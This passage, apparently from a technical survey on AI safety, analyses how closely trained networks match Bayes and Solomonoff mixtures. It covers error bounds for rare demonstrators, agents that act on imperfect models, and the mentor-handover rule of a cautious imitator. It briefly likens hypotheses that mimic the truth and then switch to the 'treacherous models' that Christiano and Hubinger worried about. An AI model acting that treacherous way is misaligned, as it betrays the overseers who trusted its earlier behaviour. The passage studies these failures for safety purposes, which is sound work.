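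The theorem is consistent with the clerk example, because the clerk's error of 524 has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ in the average and so contributes only 0.0005. Averaging Theorem 1 over the prior would not give this result, because every demonstrator would contribute a term of η, and the sum over infinitely many demonstrators would be infinite.

Li and Teng think this contrast helps explain why language models score well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, but do badly on rare tasks. They cite earlier work on distillation, in which a smaller network learns to copy a larger one. In those studies, average performance improved while performance on small subgroups got worse. This is some evidence that training leaves errors where data are scarce, although the networks copied another network and not a known Bayes mixture.

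Theorem 5 connects the average case with the individual one. Suppose people use the predictor on a mix of demonstrators in which none is more than C times as common as in training. The average error is then at most

ln 2 · (√log₂ C + √(Cη))²

above that of the best mixture for the new mix. If C is 1, this is Theorem 4. If everything in the new mix comes from one demonstrator, C is 1/w, and the formula becomes the triangle-inequality bound.

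The theorem gives developers a reason to collect more data of rare but important kinds. Suppose documents about medical emergencies make up a thousandth of the training data, the gap is 1 bit, and people use the model only for emergencies. The bound on the extra error is then about 840. If developers raise the share of these documents to a tenth, C falls to 10 and the bound to about 17. Li and Teng apply the same reasoning to fine-tuning that keeps some of the original training data in the mix. A larger share for the new task tightens its bound and loosens the bound for everything else. They suggest tagging training documents by category and minimizing the worst category's excess loss, which would remove the factor that comes from some categories being rarer than others.

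These remedies have two limits. A different mix of training data may change the gap the network reaches. The bound for a category is also still an average, so the network can do badly on a rare kind of emergency within it.

### A person in unusual circumstances

Safety often concerns a particular person in a situation that people seldom write about. Suppose that one training document in 10,000 comes from people who run power grids, that one in 1,000 of those records an emergency as it happens, and that one in 100 of those comes from an operator with the same habits as the one being imitated. This demonstrator then has a prior weight of 10⁻⁹, or about 2⁻³⁰. The exact mixture's total squared error is still at most 20.7, but for a network with a gap of 0.001 bits, η/w is a million.

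An error of that size cannot occur in a real document, because the squared error at one step never exceeds 2. Over 1,000 tokens, the total is at most 2,000 for any predictor. For a demonstrator with w = 2⁻²⁰, the triangle-inequality bound improves on that trivial limit only if the gap is below about 0.0023 bits per document, or two millionths of a bit per token. A gap of 0.1 bits per token is more than 40,000 times too large. Theorem 1 therefore gives no useful guarantee about rare individuals for a network with that gap, though its errors on them may still be small.

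The factor 1/w is also a worst case. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that the exact multiplier at any point in a sequence is the demonstrator's posterior weight divided by the prior weight, so the demonstrator's rarity matters only to the extent that the history has revealed it. If the opening of a document could have come from almost anyone, the multiplier is close to 1. If the grid operator's log has narrowed the possibilities to about a thousand equally likely kinds of writer, the operator's posterior weight is about 2⁻¹⁰. Dividing by the prior weight of 2⁻³⁰ gives a multiplier of about 2²⁰, which is a thousandth of the worst case but still about a million.

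Someone who reacts like many other trained people is therefore less exposed than the value of w suggests, because the history is never enough to identify that person. The full factor applies to people whose behaviour is both recognizable and unlike anyone else's. Emergencies tend to raise the multiplier early, since a few lines of a log are usually enough to tell that something has gone wrong.

### Learning from a limited sample

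The theorems so far take η as given. Li and Teng also examine a predictor trained by minimizing the loss on m sequences. Two parts of its gap do not come from sampling. One is the smallest gap that any predictor in its class can reach, and the other is due to imperfect optimization. The probability that the total gap exceeds their sum by any fixed margin falls exponentially as m grows.

The expected gap can still be infinite for every m. Suppose the data come from a fair coin and the learner can choose between two predictors, one that always predicts 0 and one that gives 1 a probability of 1/4. With probability 2⁻ᵐ, every observation in the sample is 0, and the first predictor then has the lower training loss. Its KL divergence from the fair coin is infinite, and an infinite value with positive probability makes the average infinite.

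Li and Teng avoid this by measuring closeness with the total squared difference between ρ and the mixture, which is always finite. The expected value of this total is at most the two fixed parts plus a term that shrinks exponentially with m. The earlier theorems still hold with different constants.

However, the constants make the result hard to apply. In the proof, the exponential rate is proportional to the square of the probability of the rarest possible training sequence. For sequences of 1,000 coin flips, if every sequence is possible, that probability is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the exponential term starts to shrink only when the number of training sequences is of order 2²⁰⁰⁰ or more. The analysis also assumes that test sequences are as long as training sequences, and it leaves longer ones as an open problem.

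### A condition that keeps every log-loss bound

Some approximations do keep the mixture's guarantees for rare demonstrators. Suppose there is a positive constant c such that

ρ(x) ≥ c · ξ(x) for every sequence x.

The mixture satisfies ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x) for every hypothesis ν, so ρ(x) is at least c · w · ν(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ ρ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + log₂(1/w) + log₂(1/c).

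The left side is ρ's total log loss on x. On every sequence, this loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most log₂(1/w) + log₂(1/c) bits. The approximation adds log₂(1/c) bits to the exact mixture's bound, once for the whole sequence, whatever the value of w. Averaging over the sequences of a true demonstrator and converting to squared errors, as for the exact mixture, gives a total expected squared error of at most ln(1/w) + ln(1/c). If c is 1/1000, this bound rises from 13.9 to 20.8 for w = 2⁻²⁰ and from 27.7 to 34.6 for w = 2⁻⁴⁰.

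A small gap does not ensure that this condition holds with a large c. The predictor that treats the clerk's list as 1,048 coin flips has a gap of only 0.001 bits, but it gives the list about 2⁻¹⁰⁴⁸ times the probability that the mixture gives it, so c can be no larger than that. A predictor with c equal to a thousandth may have a gap of almost 10 bits, about ten thousand times larger, yet its guarantee for rare demonstrators is far better.

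Ordinary training reduces the average gap but does not enforce the pointwise condition, which also covers sequences that never occur in the data. Tests can refute the condition by finding a sequence to which ρ assigns far too little probability, but no finite set of tests can confirm it.

A different training objective might help. Li and Teng analyse a network that minimizes the average squared total log loss per sequence, which penalizes a large loss on any single sequence more heavily. The ideal predictor for this objective differs from the mixture but satisfies the pointwise condition with c = 1/(2n) for n binary symbols, which adds 11 bits to the bound for 1,000 symbols. If a network only comes close to this ideal, the penalty for a rare demonstrator grows with the square root of η/w instead of η/w, where η now measures the excess in squared log loss. The bound also has an additional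 term that grows with the logarithm of n, and Li and Teng present this as an initial approach.

No computable predictor can meet the pointwise condition for the mixture over all computable hypotheses. For any such predictor, there is a computable sequence on which its log loss is at least one bit at every step. The mixture gives that sequence positive weight, so no positive c satisfies the condition. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that two computable approximations may fail on different sequences and keep disagreeing no matter how much data they share, whereas exact Solomonoff predictors based on different programming languages almost surely converge.

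Even the average gap grows without limit as sequences get longer. Suwandi proves that for any computable predictor, this gap is at least 0.678 · w · n − 1 bits on sequences of length n, where w is the weight of a sequence constructed to defeat that predictor. If w is 2⁻²⁰, the lower bound is positive only after about 1.5 million symbols, so it does not rule out a small gap on documents of ordinary length.

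Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that dominance provably makes Solomonoff's predictor reliable, and that it is unclear what the predictor's preference for simple hypotheses adds. If that is right, experiments showing that neural networks prefer simple functions do not establish that the guarantee holds for those networks.

### Keeping only the best hypothesis

An approximation can also go wrong by replacing the average with a single hypothesis. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, analyse two ways of doing this. The static method selects the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight and uses its prediction. For each possible next action, the dynamic method finds the hypothesis that best explains the history with that action added, then sets the action's probability in proportion to that hypothesis's score. If the class contains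 the true demonstrator, the total squared error is at most 21/w for the static method and 1/w + ln(1/w) for the dynamic one. For w = 2⁻²⁰, these bounds are about 22 million and 1.05 million, compared with 13.9 for the mixture.

An example from Poland and Hutter shows how errors of this size arise. The demonstrator always takes action 1. The class contains N equally weighted hypotheses, of which one is true and the other N − 1 agree with it until some step, different for each, and then predict action 0 forever. At each of the first N − 1 steps, one hypothesis that still fits the data predicts 0 and another predicts 1, with equal scores, so the dynamic method gives each action a probability of one half. With N = 2²⁰, its total squared error is about 524,000. The static method can do even worse. If it breaks ties in favour of the hypothesis that is about to switch, it predicts the wrong action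 with certainty at each of these steps.

The mixture gives action 0 a probability of 1/N at the first step, 1/(N − 1) at the second, and so on up to one half. Its squared errors sum to less than 1.3, and its total log loss is exactly 20 bits. The wrong hypotheses behave much like the treacherous models that Christiano and Hubinger worried about.

Poland and Hutter also describe a less alarming case, a fair coin whose alternatives in the class have rates very close to one half. The static method's total error is again of order 1/w, but it consists of small errors spread over an enormous number of steps, which they consider tolerable.

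Poland and Hutter note that fitting a neural network with a complexity penalty and then using only that network approximates, in the abstract, the static method. The comparison applies to training, not to the forward pass. It is imperfect because the static method chooses again after every observation and a finished network does not.

An optimizer will rarely find the very best setting. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, study learners that settle for a hypothesis whose score is close to the best. The score is λ · log₂(1/w) plus the hypothesis's log loss on the data so far, where λ sets the strength of the preference for simple hypotheses. If the chosen hypothesis is always within a fixed C bits of the best score and λ is at least 1, the total squared error is at most

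336 · λ · 2^(C/λ) / w.

With λ = 1, every extra bit of tolerance doubles the bound, and Li and colleagues prove that this dependence is close to the best possible. If λ is below 1 and the class contains all computable hypotheses, the total error can be infinite, because a learner may choose hypotheses that have memorized the data.

A tolerance of a fixed percentage is worse, because the total error can then be infinite for every λ. Suppose a learner accepts any score within 1% of the best. After a million tokens at 2 bits each, the tolerance is 20,000 bits, and it keeps growing with the data. A hypothesis that loses 0.02 bits more per token than the truth always stays acceptable. Developers usually compare models by loss per token, and a fixed gap in loss per token also adds up to a total that grows with the data.

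### When the predictor's actions shape its inputs

In all these results, the demonstrator produces the sequence and the predictor has no effect on it. Suwandi considers an agent that uses ρ as a model of the world and chooses actions based on its predictions. The training data come from a different policy, which may rarely have taken the actions that the agent now prefers. The coverage ratio κ is the largest factor by which any combination of history and action is more common under the agent than it was in training. In the bound for a single environment, κη/w replaces η/w. Suppose w = 2⁻²⁰, η = 0.001, and κ = 100 because the agent prefers an action that the training policy took once in a hundred times. The triangle-inequality bound then rises from 941 to about 75,000.

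Suwandi proves that the two kinds of rarity can multiply. For one fixed universal mixture and one fixed pair of policies, the extra error is of order κη · 2ᴷ in infinitely many computable environments. At any fixed length, a computable predictor can make these errors, so considering only computable predictors does not remove them.

The order of events matters too. If the history does not distinguish between environments at any step where the agent acts, only κ matters. But if the agent takes a rare action and then sees something that identifies a rare environment, both factors can affect all later predictions.

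The agent also tends to choose actions where the model is wrong. In one of Suwandi's examples, it chooses a string of 20 binary actions. Every string but one gives a reward with probability 1/2. The remaining string gives a reward with probability 1/4, but the model predicts 3/4, so the agent chooses it. Random training behaviour tries that string only once in 2²⁰ episodes on average, so the gap is less than a millionth of a bit. The class contains only one environment, so the failure doesn't depend on a low prior weight.

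For a planner whose total reward lies between 0 and 1, the difference between a policy's value under ρ and under the mixture is at most

δ + √(0.35 · c · η),

where δ is the probability that the policy enters a situation more than c times as common as in training. With c = 100, η = 0.001 and δ = 1%, the difference is at most about 0.2. Suwandi shows that neither part of the formula can go. A policy that enters an untried situation 1% of the time can be wrong about its value by 0.01 even if η is zero.

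A gap that is small over whole episodes can still be large after a rare event. If a history occurs in one training episode in 10,000, a gap of 0.001 bits over the episode allows a gap of up to 10 bits after that history. Limited memory also sets a minimum for η. If the first symbol is a fair coin flip and the second always repeats it, a predictor that forgets the first symbol loses one bit more than the mixture, however long it is trained.

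Suwandi's theorems concern predictions of the world's responses, so they do not directly cover an imitator's choice of actions. Still, an imitator that produces a whole sequence on its own also enters histories that the mixture would rarely or never produce. With a gap of 0.001 bits, it can put up to 0.07% of its probability on sequences that the mixture would never produce, which is about one sequence in 1,400.

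Approximation error also affects the decision to hand over to a mentor in the Golden Handcuffs design. Suwandi analyses a simplified version with a fixed number of steps. If b is the largest error in probability the network can make, its expected value can be wrong by up to (L + 1) · b, where −L is the worst reward the agent allows for. If L is 2¹⁰⁰, b must be smaller than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to keep this error below one unit of reward. Developers could raise the threshold by (L + 1) · b to be sure of never missing a handover. But the design's threshold is −1 and the highest reward is 1, so the agent would then always hand over if b were more than about 2/(L + 1).

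Even if a network handed over to the mentor exactly when the ideal agent does, its own choices could still be unsafe. Suwandi gives an example with two equally likely environments. In one, action 0 succeeds and action 1 fails, and in the other the results are reversed. The exact mixture rates the actions equally, and the ideal agent breaks the tie by choosing action 0. A network that rates action 1 slightly higher chooses action 1. Neither agent hands over to the mentor. In the first environment, the ideal agent never fails and the network always does, however small the error in its ratings.

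## How closely trained networks match the Bayes predictor

Measuring the approximation gap η requires the Bayes mixture's predictions, which nobody can compute for most data. Researchers therefore generate the data themselves. They choose the hypotheses and the prior, train a network on sequences sampled from the resulting mixture, and compare the network's predictions with the exact Bayes predictions.

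### Gaps on artificial sources

Feder and Urbanke also studied sources much more complex than coin flips, in which one part of a sequence carries information about another. In their product source, each token stands for a pair of symbols, and each half of the pair follows its own table, which gives the probabilities of its next value for every current value. With 64 tokens, a predictor that uses the pairing has to learn two 8 × 8 tables instead of one 64 × 64 table. A harder version has 16 tokens and randomly reassigns them to pairs in every sequence, so the predictor must also work out which token stands for which pair.

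In two other sources, each token has its own list of next-token probabilities. These lists are either unrelated or distorted copies of one common list, which the predictor has to infer. The table shows the gap, in bits per token, between trained transformers and the exact Bayes predictor. Where there are two figures, they come from two training runs.

| Source | Where in the sequence | Two layers | Larger network |
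|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, fixed code | Largest gap | 0.124 | 0.044 and 0.049 (four layers) |
| Unrelated lists | Largest gap | 0.087 | 0.037 and 0.041 (four layers) |
| Mixture of three sources | After 4 tokens | 0.020 and 0.019 | 0.005 and 0.003 (four layers) |
| Pairs, hidden code | After 1,024 tokens | 0.105 and 0.096 | 0.002 and 0.002 (eight layers) |

On the source with a common list, eight-layer networks stayed within 0.007 bits of the exact predictor over the first 64 tokens and within 0.0052 bits at tokens 256 and 1,024.

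The two-layer networks did badly on the hidden code. Measured against a predictor that knows the code and the tables, the exact predictor loses an extra 0.038 bits per token after 1,024 tokens, and a Bayes predictor that ignores the pairing loses an extra 0.124. The two-layer networks lost an extra 0.143 and 0.134, so they had apparently learned nothing useful about the pairs. The eight-layer networks lost an extra 0.040, almost the same as the exact predictor. They also trained on four times as many sequences, so the experiment does not show whether the extra layers or the extra data closed the gap.

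Even a gap of 0.005 bits per token adds up to about 5 bits over 1,024 tokens, which is roughly two thousand times the largest total gap that would give a useful bound for a one-in-a-million demonstrator.

The coin experiments also show that a network can learn a prior accurately. Feder and Urbanke tested their two coin networks on biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Over 256 flips, the network trained on only those biases lost 2.293 bits less than the one trained on all biases, close to the exactly calculated difference of 2.290 bits.

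### Copying the Bayes predictor's mistakes

A network could match these curves and still behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. Feder and Urbanke therefore ran four more tests and derived a prediction for each from the Bayes predictor. Two put the networks in a situation that could not occur in the training data.

In one test, a network trained on the 64-token source with a fixed code received sequences with the 64 labels randomly permuted. Each label could still be read as a pair, but the two halves no longer followed separate tables. The Bayes predictor for the training source allows only separate tables, so more data cannot correct it. Its extra loss approaches a fixed limit, which Feder and Urbanke calculated as 2.237 bits per token for one setting of the source. After 1,024 tokens, the exact predictor's loss on the test sequences was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309.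 A cruder method that counts which token follows which would eventually learn the permuted source.

In the other, the source changed after 256 tokens, when new tables replaced one or both of those behind the pairs. The Bayes predictor assumes that a source never changes, so it keeps giving the old observations full weight. Its extra loss should double when both tables change, because the two halves contribute separately. At token 1,024, a single change added 0.173 bits per token, so two changes should add 0.345, and the transformer's figure was 0.350. Any predictor that treats the two halves separately and alike would show this doubling. The transformer's loss also followed the Bayes predictor's before, during and after the change, which is better evidence of a match.

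The remaining tests used sequences from the training family. When a token appears for the first time, the sequence contains no direct evidence of what tends to follow it, but in the source with a common list, the rest of the sequence gives indirect evidence. Eight-layer networks used this evidence almost as well as the exact predictor, differing from it by at most 0.015 bits. In the source with unrelated lists there is no such evidence, so the correct prediction is uniform, and the network's predictions were nearly uniform.

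For the last test, Feder and Urbanke trained a second network on shuffled sequences, from which it could learn how often tokens occur but not which follows which. The difference between the two networks' losses measures how much token order helps prediction. At one setting it was 0.263 bits per token, and the corresponding Bayesian calculation gave 0.262. When order carried no information, both the network and the Bayes predictor did slightly worse than their counterparts that could not use order.

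The scrambled-label result matters most for the guarantees. A network that closely matches a Bayes mixture also shares the mixture's realizability assumption, and it keeps making the mixture's errors when that assumption is false. Feder and Urbanke expect language models to behave similarly on text unlike their training data, with an extra loss that longer prompts don't remove.

### How the networks do it

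Matching the Bayes predictor's loss does not show what a network computes. Agarwal and colleagues looked inside small transformers on tasks where the correct prediction is known exactly at every step. In one task, a random rule pairs each of 20inputs with a different one of 20 outputs, and the network sees the pairs one at a time. After 18 pairs, two outputs remain for the next input, and the correct prediction gives each a probability of one half. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules, so the network cannot have memorized them. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the entropy of the exact prediction (a measure of its uncertainty) to within 0.003 bits on average. A network of similar size without attention, the mechanism transformers use to look back at earlier tokens, was off by 1.85 bits.

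Two different predictions can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions and found divergences below 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Some difference is unavoidable, because the exact prediction gives zero probability to an output that has already appeared, while a transformer's final step gives every symbol a positive probability. These leftover probabilities hardly matter for prediction, but they are the main concern for an imitator that must never do certain things, and average entropy doesn't reveal them.

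In another task, the network tracks a process that moves at random between five hidden states. Each prompt begins with the parameters of the process, so the network doesn't have to learn them. Over the 20 steps used in training, the average error was 0.000075 bits. It rose to 0.0125 bits over 30 steps and 0.029 bits over 50, which is nearly 400 times the error over 20 steps but still small.

Disabling parts of the network gave some evidence about how it works. In the matching task, removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one attention unit in the first layer mattered far more than the others. In the tracking task, a version without attention in its top two layers was off by only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps, but by 0.56 bits at 30 steps and 1.79 at 50. Its error at 20 steps was already 21 times the full network's, but too small to suggest how badly it would do on longer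 sequences. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the network sets up a representation of the hypotheses early and then rules them out layer by layer, which fits these results.

When exact Bayesian prediction takes a lot of computation, networks seem to learn an approximation whose quality depends on their depth. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, used a source in which the next token depends on one of several earlier tokens, chosen at random with hidden probabilities. The Bayes predictor for this source has no closed formula. They constructed a three-layer transformer that carries out one step of an iterative method for estimating the hidden probabilities, and proved that the result is a first-order approximation to the Bayes predictor. Networks trained from scratch had predictions and attention patterns similar to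 those of the constructed transformer, and deeper ones performed about as well as several steps of the method.

Müller and colleagues train transformers on artificial data sets to make Bayesian predictions. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) studies this method for Gaussian process regression, which fits an unknown function with error bars and has a formula for the exact prediction. The paper proves that some setting of a transformer's parameters approximates the exact mean and variance with an error that shrinks exponentially in the number of layers. The layers act as an iterative solver that stops after a fixed number of steps. Data sets larger than those used in training make the problem harder, and the network handles them only if it normalizes its attention. The proof shows that good parameters exist but not that training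 finds them, although the simulations agreed with the theory. On a set of house prices, a trained network stayed close to the exact method except in areas with no nearby sales.

### Training on random programs

The closest experiment to Solomonoff induction is still by Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained networks on the output of random programs. The programs were written in a language with seven instructions, and each ran for at most 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols. Nobody can compute the ideal predictor for such data exactly, so they used an upper bound on its loss. If a program of length K bits printed a sequence, the Solomonoff mixture has a loss of at most about K bits on it, by dominance. They shortened each program by deleting instructions that had no effect, and used the shortened program's prior probability to set the bound.

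All the networks had a lower average loss than this bound, and larger networks did better. But a network can beat the bound without closely matching the mixture, because a bound based on one program can be far above the mixture's actual loss. For example, if the bound is 30 bits and the mixture would lose 12, a network that loses 25 beats the bound but still loses 13 bits more than the mixture.

They also trained networks on sources whose Bayes predictor can be computed exactly, using an algorithm called context tree weighting. Each source produces bits whose probabilities depend on a varying number of previous bits. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched the Bayes predictor on sequences of 256 symbols, but on sequences of 1,024 symbols the LSTMs did best and the transformers failed. That failure is a serious difference from exact mixtures, whose bounds hold at every length.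 Errors also grew in the tracking and regression tasks once the input was longer than anything in training.

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) replaces the loose bound with an exact calculation on a much smaller scale. Ozelim and Zenil took a programming language with five instructions, ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, and gave shorter programs more weight. They could then compute the exact posterior for any set of examples, which they used to test existing language models instead of training new ones.

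### Language models and Solomonoff induction

No such comparison is possible for human-written text, because nobody can write down the mixture over human writers. None of the experiments above measures η for a human demonstrator. Claims about language models rest on theoretical arguments, artificial tasks like the one Ozelim and Zenil set, and tests of whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another.

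Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, make the boldest theoretical claim, that training approximates Solomonoff's prior and next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction. Their argument turns a language model into a set of programs. The model's predictions can compress any text x into a code whose length is about the model's total log loss on x. A program that contains this code, some decoding information and a random seed can then reproduce x and continue it. Adding up the weights of these programs over all seeds gives a quantity M̄(x). Since Solomonoff's M(x) is a sum over all programs, including these, M̄(x) ≤ M(x). Lower loss means shorter codes and a larger M̄(x), so training pushes M̄ up towards M. For a text of length t, Wan and Mei derive

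M̄(next token | x) ≈ t² / (4(t + 1)²) · P(next token | x),

where P is the language model's prediction. The factor in front is the same for every token, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* replies that a lower bound can rise without coming close to its target. All the other programs that print x also contribute to M(x), and the construction does not show that their contribution is small. According to the same paper, a later version of Wan and Mei's work states as an assumption that M̄ is close to M.

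This objection is right, and a further weakness is that the algebra works for any predictor. The same steps would lead to the conclusion that a predictor that always gives heads and tails equal probability approximates Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei also build the trained parameters into the universal computer, so that the programs don't have to include them. In theory this changes the prior by only a constant factor, but for a model with a billion 16-bit parameters the change can be as large as 16 billion bits. The construction shows that a language model corresponds to a legitimate part of Solomonoff's sum, but it doesn't establish how close the model's predictions are to Solomonoff's.

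The Shannon paper also tests dominance directly, using the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a predictor like Laplace's rule that adds one half to each symbol count instead of one. If a Bayes mixture gives this code a prior weight of 0.1, the mixture's loss exceeds the code's by at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits on any sequence. The test sequences used three digits and came from a class of 177,591 simple generators. All 26 language models tested, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, exceeded the 3.32-bit bound on their worst 24-symbol sequences. The best model's loss exceeded the code's by 4.5 bits, the median model's by 36.5 and the worst model's by 128.

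Trailing by more than 3.32 bits does not rule out a mixture, because a language model might give the counting rule less weight. Six of the models were therefore tested on longer sequences, up to 256 symbols. For three of them the shortfall settled at between 7 and 13 bits, as it would for a mixture that gave the rule a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,192. For the other three it kept growing, which no fixed weight could explain if the growth continued indefinitely. The test also discarded the probability that a model gave to anything other than the three digits, up to 83% for one model, so it measured only part of each model's predictions, and on unusual input. The results are good evidence against treating language models as close approximations to Solomonoff induction, but weaker evidence against their being mixtures over the kinds of text they trained on.

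### Tests of language models on hidden programs

Ozelim and Zenil showed language models up to eight examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs and asked for the output on a new input. They also revealed other outputs one symbol at a time and recorded the models' predictions at each step. Their score compares a model's probabilities with the exact posterior. A perfect match scores 1, the worst possible result scores 0, and a predictor that gives equal probability to "0", "1" and "end" scores 0.5. Of the 46 models that provided usable probabilities, 45 scored below 0.5, although some of these answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 86% right and scored 0.33.

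The models had no information about the programming language or the weights, so a low score may reflect a different prior as much as poor reasoning. The "end" symbol caused 89% of the mismatch on the symbol-by-symbol task, partly because Ozelim and Zenil left out very short outputs. When they scored only the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 test runs still fell below the equivalent of 0.5.

A different measurement depends less on the prior. Every program in the task is deterministic, so each new example either eliminates a program or is consistent with it. The true program's posterior probability can therefore never fall, whatever the prior. A Bayesian predictor can still abandon a correct answer early on, because several programs may support that answer, and if an example eliminates most of them, a wrong answer can become the most probable. Once all the surviving programs agree, the answer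 can no longer change.

The exact predictor lost a correct answer 46 times and gained one 406 times. Every loss came at the first or second example, and it had recovered from all of them by the end. Across 98 complete runs, the language models lost a correct answer 6,545 times and gained one 13,702 times. In 24% of the cases where a model had found the right answer at some point, its final answer was wrong. A Bayesian with an odd prior might show a few such reversals, but so many of them, so late, are hard to reconcile with any sensible prior over these programs. Post-training seems to increase the number of losses. One 14-billion-parameter model had 9 losses in its pretrained version, 39 after instruction tuning and 54 after training for reasoning.

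Ozelim and Zenil also applied the log₂(1/w) cap. In 86.7% of about 24,000 sequences, the model's total loss was above 10 bits, so a mixture with the same losses would need to give the true program a weight below 1/1,024. Such a low weight is quite possible, since there are many programs and the sequences end after at most nine predictions.

### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian? A Martingale Perspective*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the prior. It applies when the order of the observations carries no information, as with the clerk's forms. After AABAA, the mixture over the clerk's three possible rates gives desk A a probability of 0.666. If the next form goes to A, this rises to 0.702, and if it goes to B, it falls to 0.595. The average of these two, weighted by the probability of each choice, is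 still 0.666. A Bayes predictor's prediction can change with each observation, but the expected change is zero. If a model's predictions drift on average as it continues a sequence with its own samples, it is not a Bayes predictor for data of this kind.

Falck and colleagues found such violations in language models. They also found that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would, and concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian.

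The conclusion holds for data whose order doesn't matter. Order matters a great deal in ordinary text, and a mixture trained on text will give some weight to sources in which a run of A's helps predict what follows. Such a mixture can fail the test and still be Bayesian. Every predictor is trivially the Bayes mixture for a class that contains only itself, so asking whether a language model is Bayesian is meaningful only once a class and a prior are specified. The guarantees require a class that contains the human demonstrator with a reasonable weight, and none of these tests examines such a class.

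### Gradient descent as a sampler

Unlike the experiments so far, which concern the forward pass, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, by Mingard and colleagues, is about training. They trained networks on small classification problems many times, from different random starting points, until each network fitted all the training examples. For each run they recorded the labels the network gave to a fixed set of test examples, and treated this list as the function the network had learned. They took the share of runs that ended with a given function as its probability under gradient descent. They compared this with the Bayesian probability that a network with random parameters computes the function, given that it fits the training data. They estimated the Bayesian probability with Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide networks. The two probabilities correlated well, and both favoured simple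 functions with few errors. Smaller differences remained, which depended on training settings such as the choice of optimizer.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew random parameters until a network fit the training data perfectly, which amounts to sampling from the Bayesian posterior. On the very small data sets where this is feasible, these networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent.

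Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the agreement between random and trained networks depends on the network's shape. Making networks deeper affected both in much the same way. Making them wider improved only the trained networks, so the improvement came from gradient descent. The posterior is therefore a good first guess at what training will produce, but the optimizer adds its own bias. Nobody has made comparable measurements on a large language model.

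Repeated training also reveals little about rare outcomes. Suppose a dangerous function has a posterior probability of one in a billion, and gradient descent reaches it with a thousand times that probability. The chance of seeing it at least once in 100,000 training runs would be only about 10%.

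## Telling a network's uncertainty from disagreement among hypotheses

The cautious imitator queries when its leading hypotheses disagree. A network outputs only an averaged prediction, so making it cautious in the same way requires detecting the disagreement by other means.

Suppose a network predicts that a new clerk will send the next form to desk A with probability 0.5. The clerk may toss a fair coin for every form, or may always use the same desk, which the network cannot determine. For the coin-tossing clerk, every leading hypothesis gives each desk a probability of 0.5, so the cautious imitator acts without asking. For the fixed-desk clerk, one hypothesis gives desk A a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, so the lowest probability for each desk is 0 and the cautious imitator always queries. An imitator that samples from the network's output behaves the same way with both clerks.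 It copies the coin-tossing clerk perfectly, but half the time it sends the form to a desk the fixed-desk clerk never uses.

Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, because more records of that clerk would not reduce it. Uncertainty about the desk is epistemic, and one observation would remove it. The standard way to separate the two uses entropy:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information.

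The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The expected entropy, which measures aleatoric uncertainty, is the posterior-weighted average of the entropies under the separate hypotheses. The mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, is the average number of bits the next outcome would reveal about which hypothesis is true.

| Clerk | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Query probability (α = 0.005) |
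|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed desk, A or B equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier example, after AABAA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| Fixed desk, 99% likely to be A | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 1 |

Mutual information can't replace the query rule. It is 0.08 bits both after AABAA and for the clerk who almost certainly uses desk A, but the cautious imitator asks about that clerk every time. Mutual information counts each hypothesis in proportion to its weight, while the top-set rule lets any hypothesis in the set block an action, however small its weight. A system that queried only when mutual information exceeded some threshold could therefore ignore an unlikely hypothesis that predicts something very different.

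### Why single outcomes hide the difference

Suppose each training record contains one form from a different clerk, who sends it to desk A or desk B. Half the forms go to each desk, in random order, whether every clerk tosses a coin or half the clerks always use desk A and the rest always use desk B. No training method can tell these populations apart from such data, however much there is.

Some researchers have tried to make networks report epistemic uncertainty directly by training them to output a distribution over probabilities. The usual loss is the average log loss over that distribution. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show why this fails. If a network reports that a clerk's rate of choosing one of two desks is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, its average loss is 1.32 bits whichever desk the clerk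 chooses. If it puts all its weight on 0.5, its loss is only 1 bit. They prove that with log loss, and with other standard losses, the report that minimizes the loss always puts all its weight on one value, even after only a handful of observations.

A common remedy adds a penalty for reports that are far from uniform. Bengs and colleagues prove that a weak enough penalty still leads to false certainty, while a strong enough one prevents the network from ever becoming certain. In their simulation, the entropy of the report could range from 0 for complete certainty to 9.97 for complete uncertainty. With a very weak penalty, the entropy was 0 after 10 observations. With the strongest, it was still 4.87 after 100,000. The results were nearly the same for a fair coin as for an event with a probability of 5%, so the reported uncertainty mostly reflected the designer's choice of penalty.

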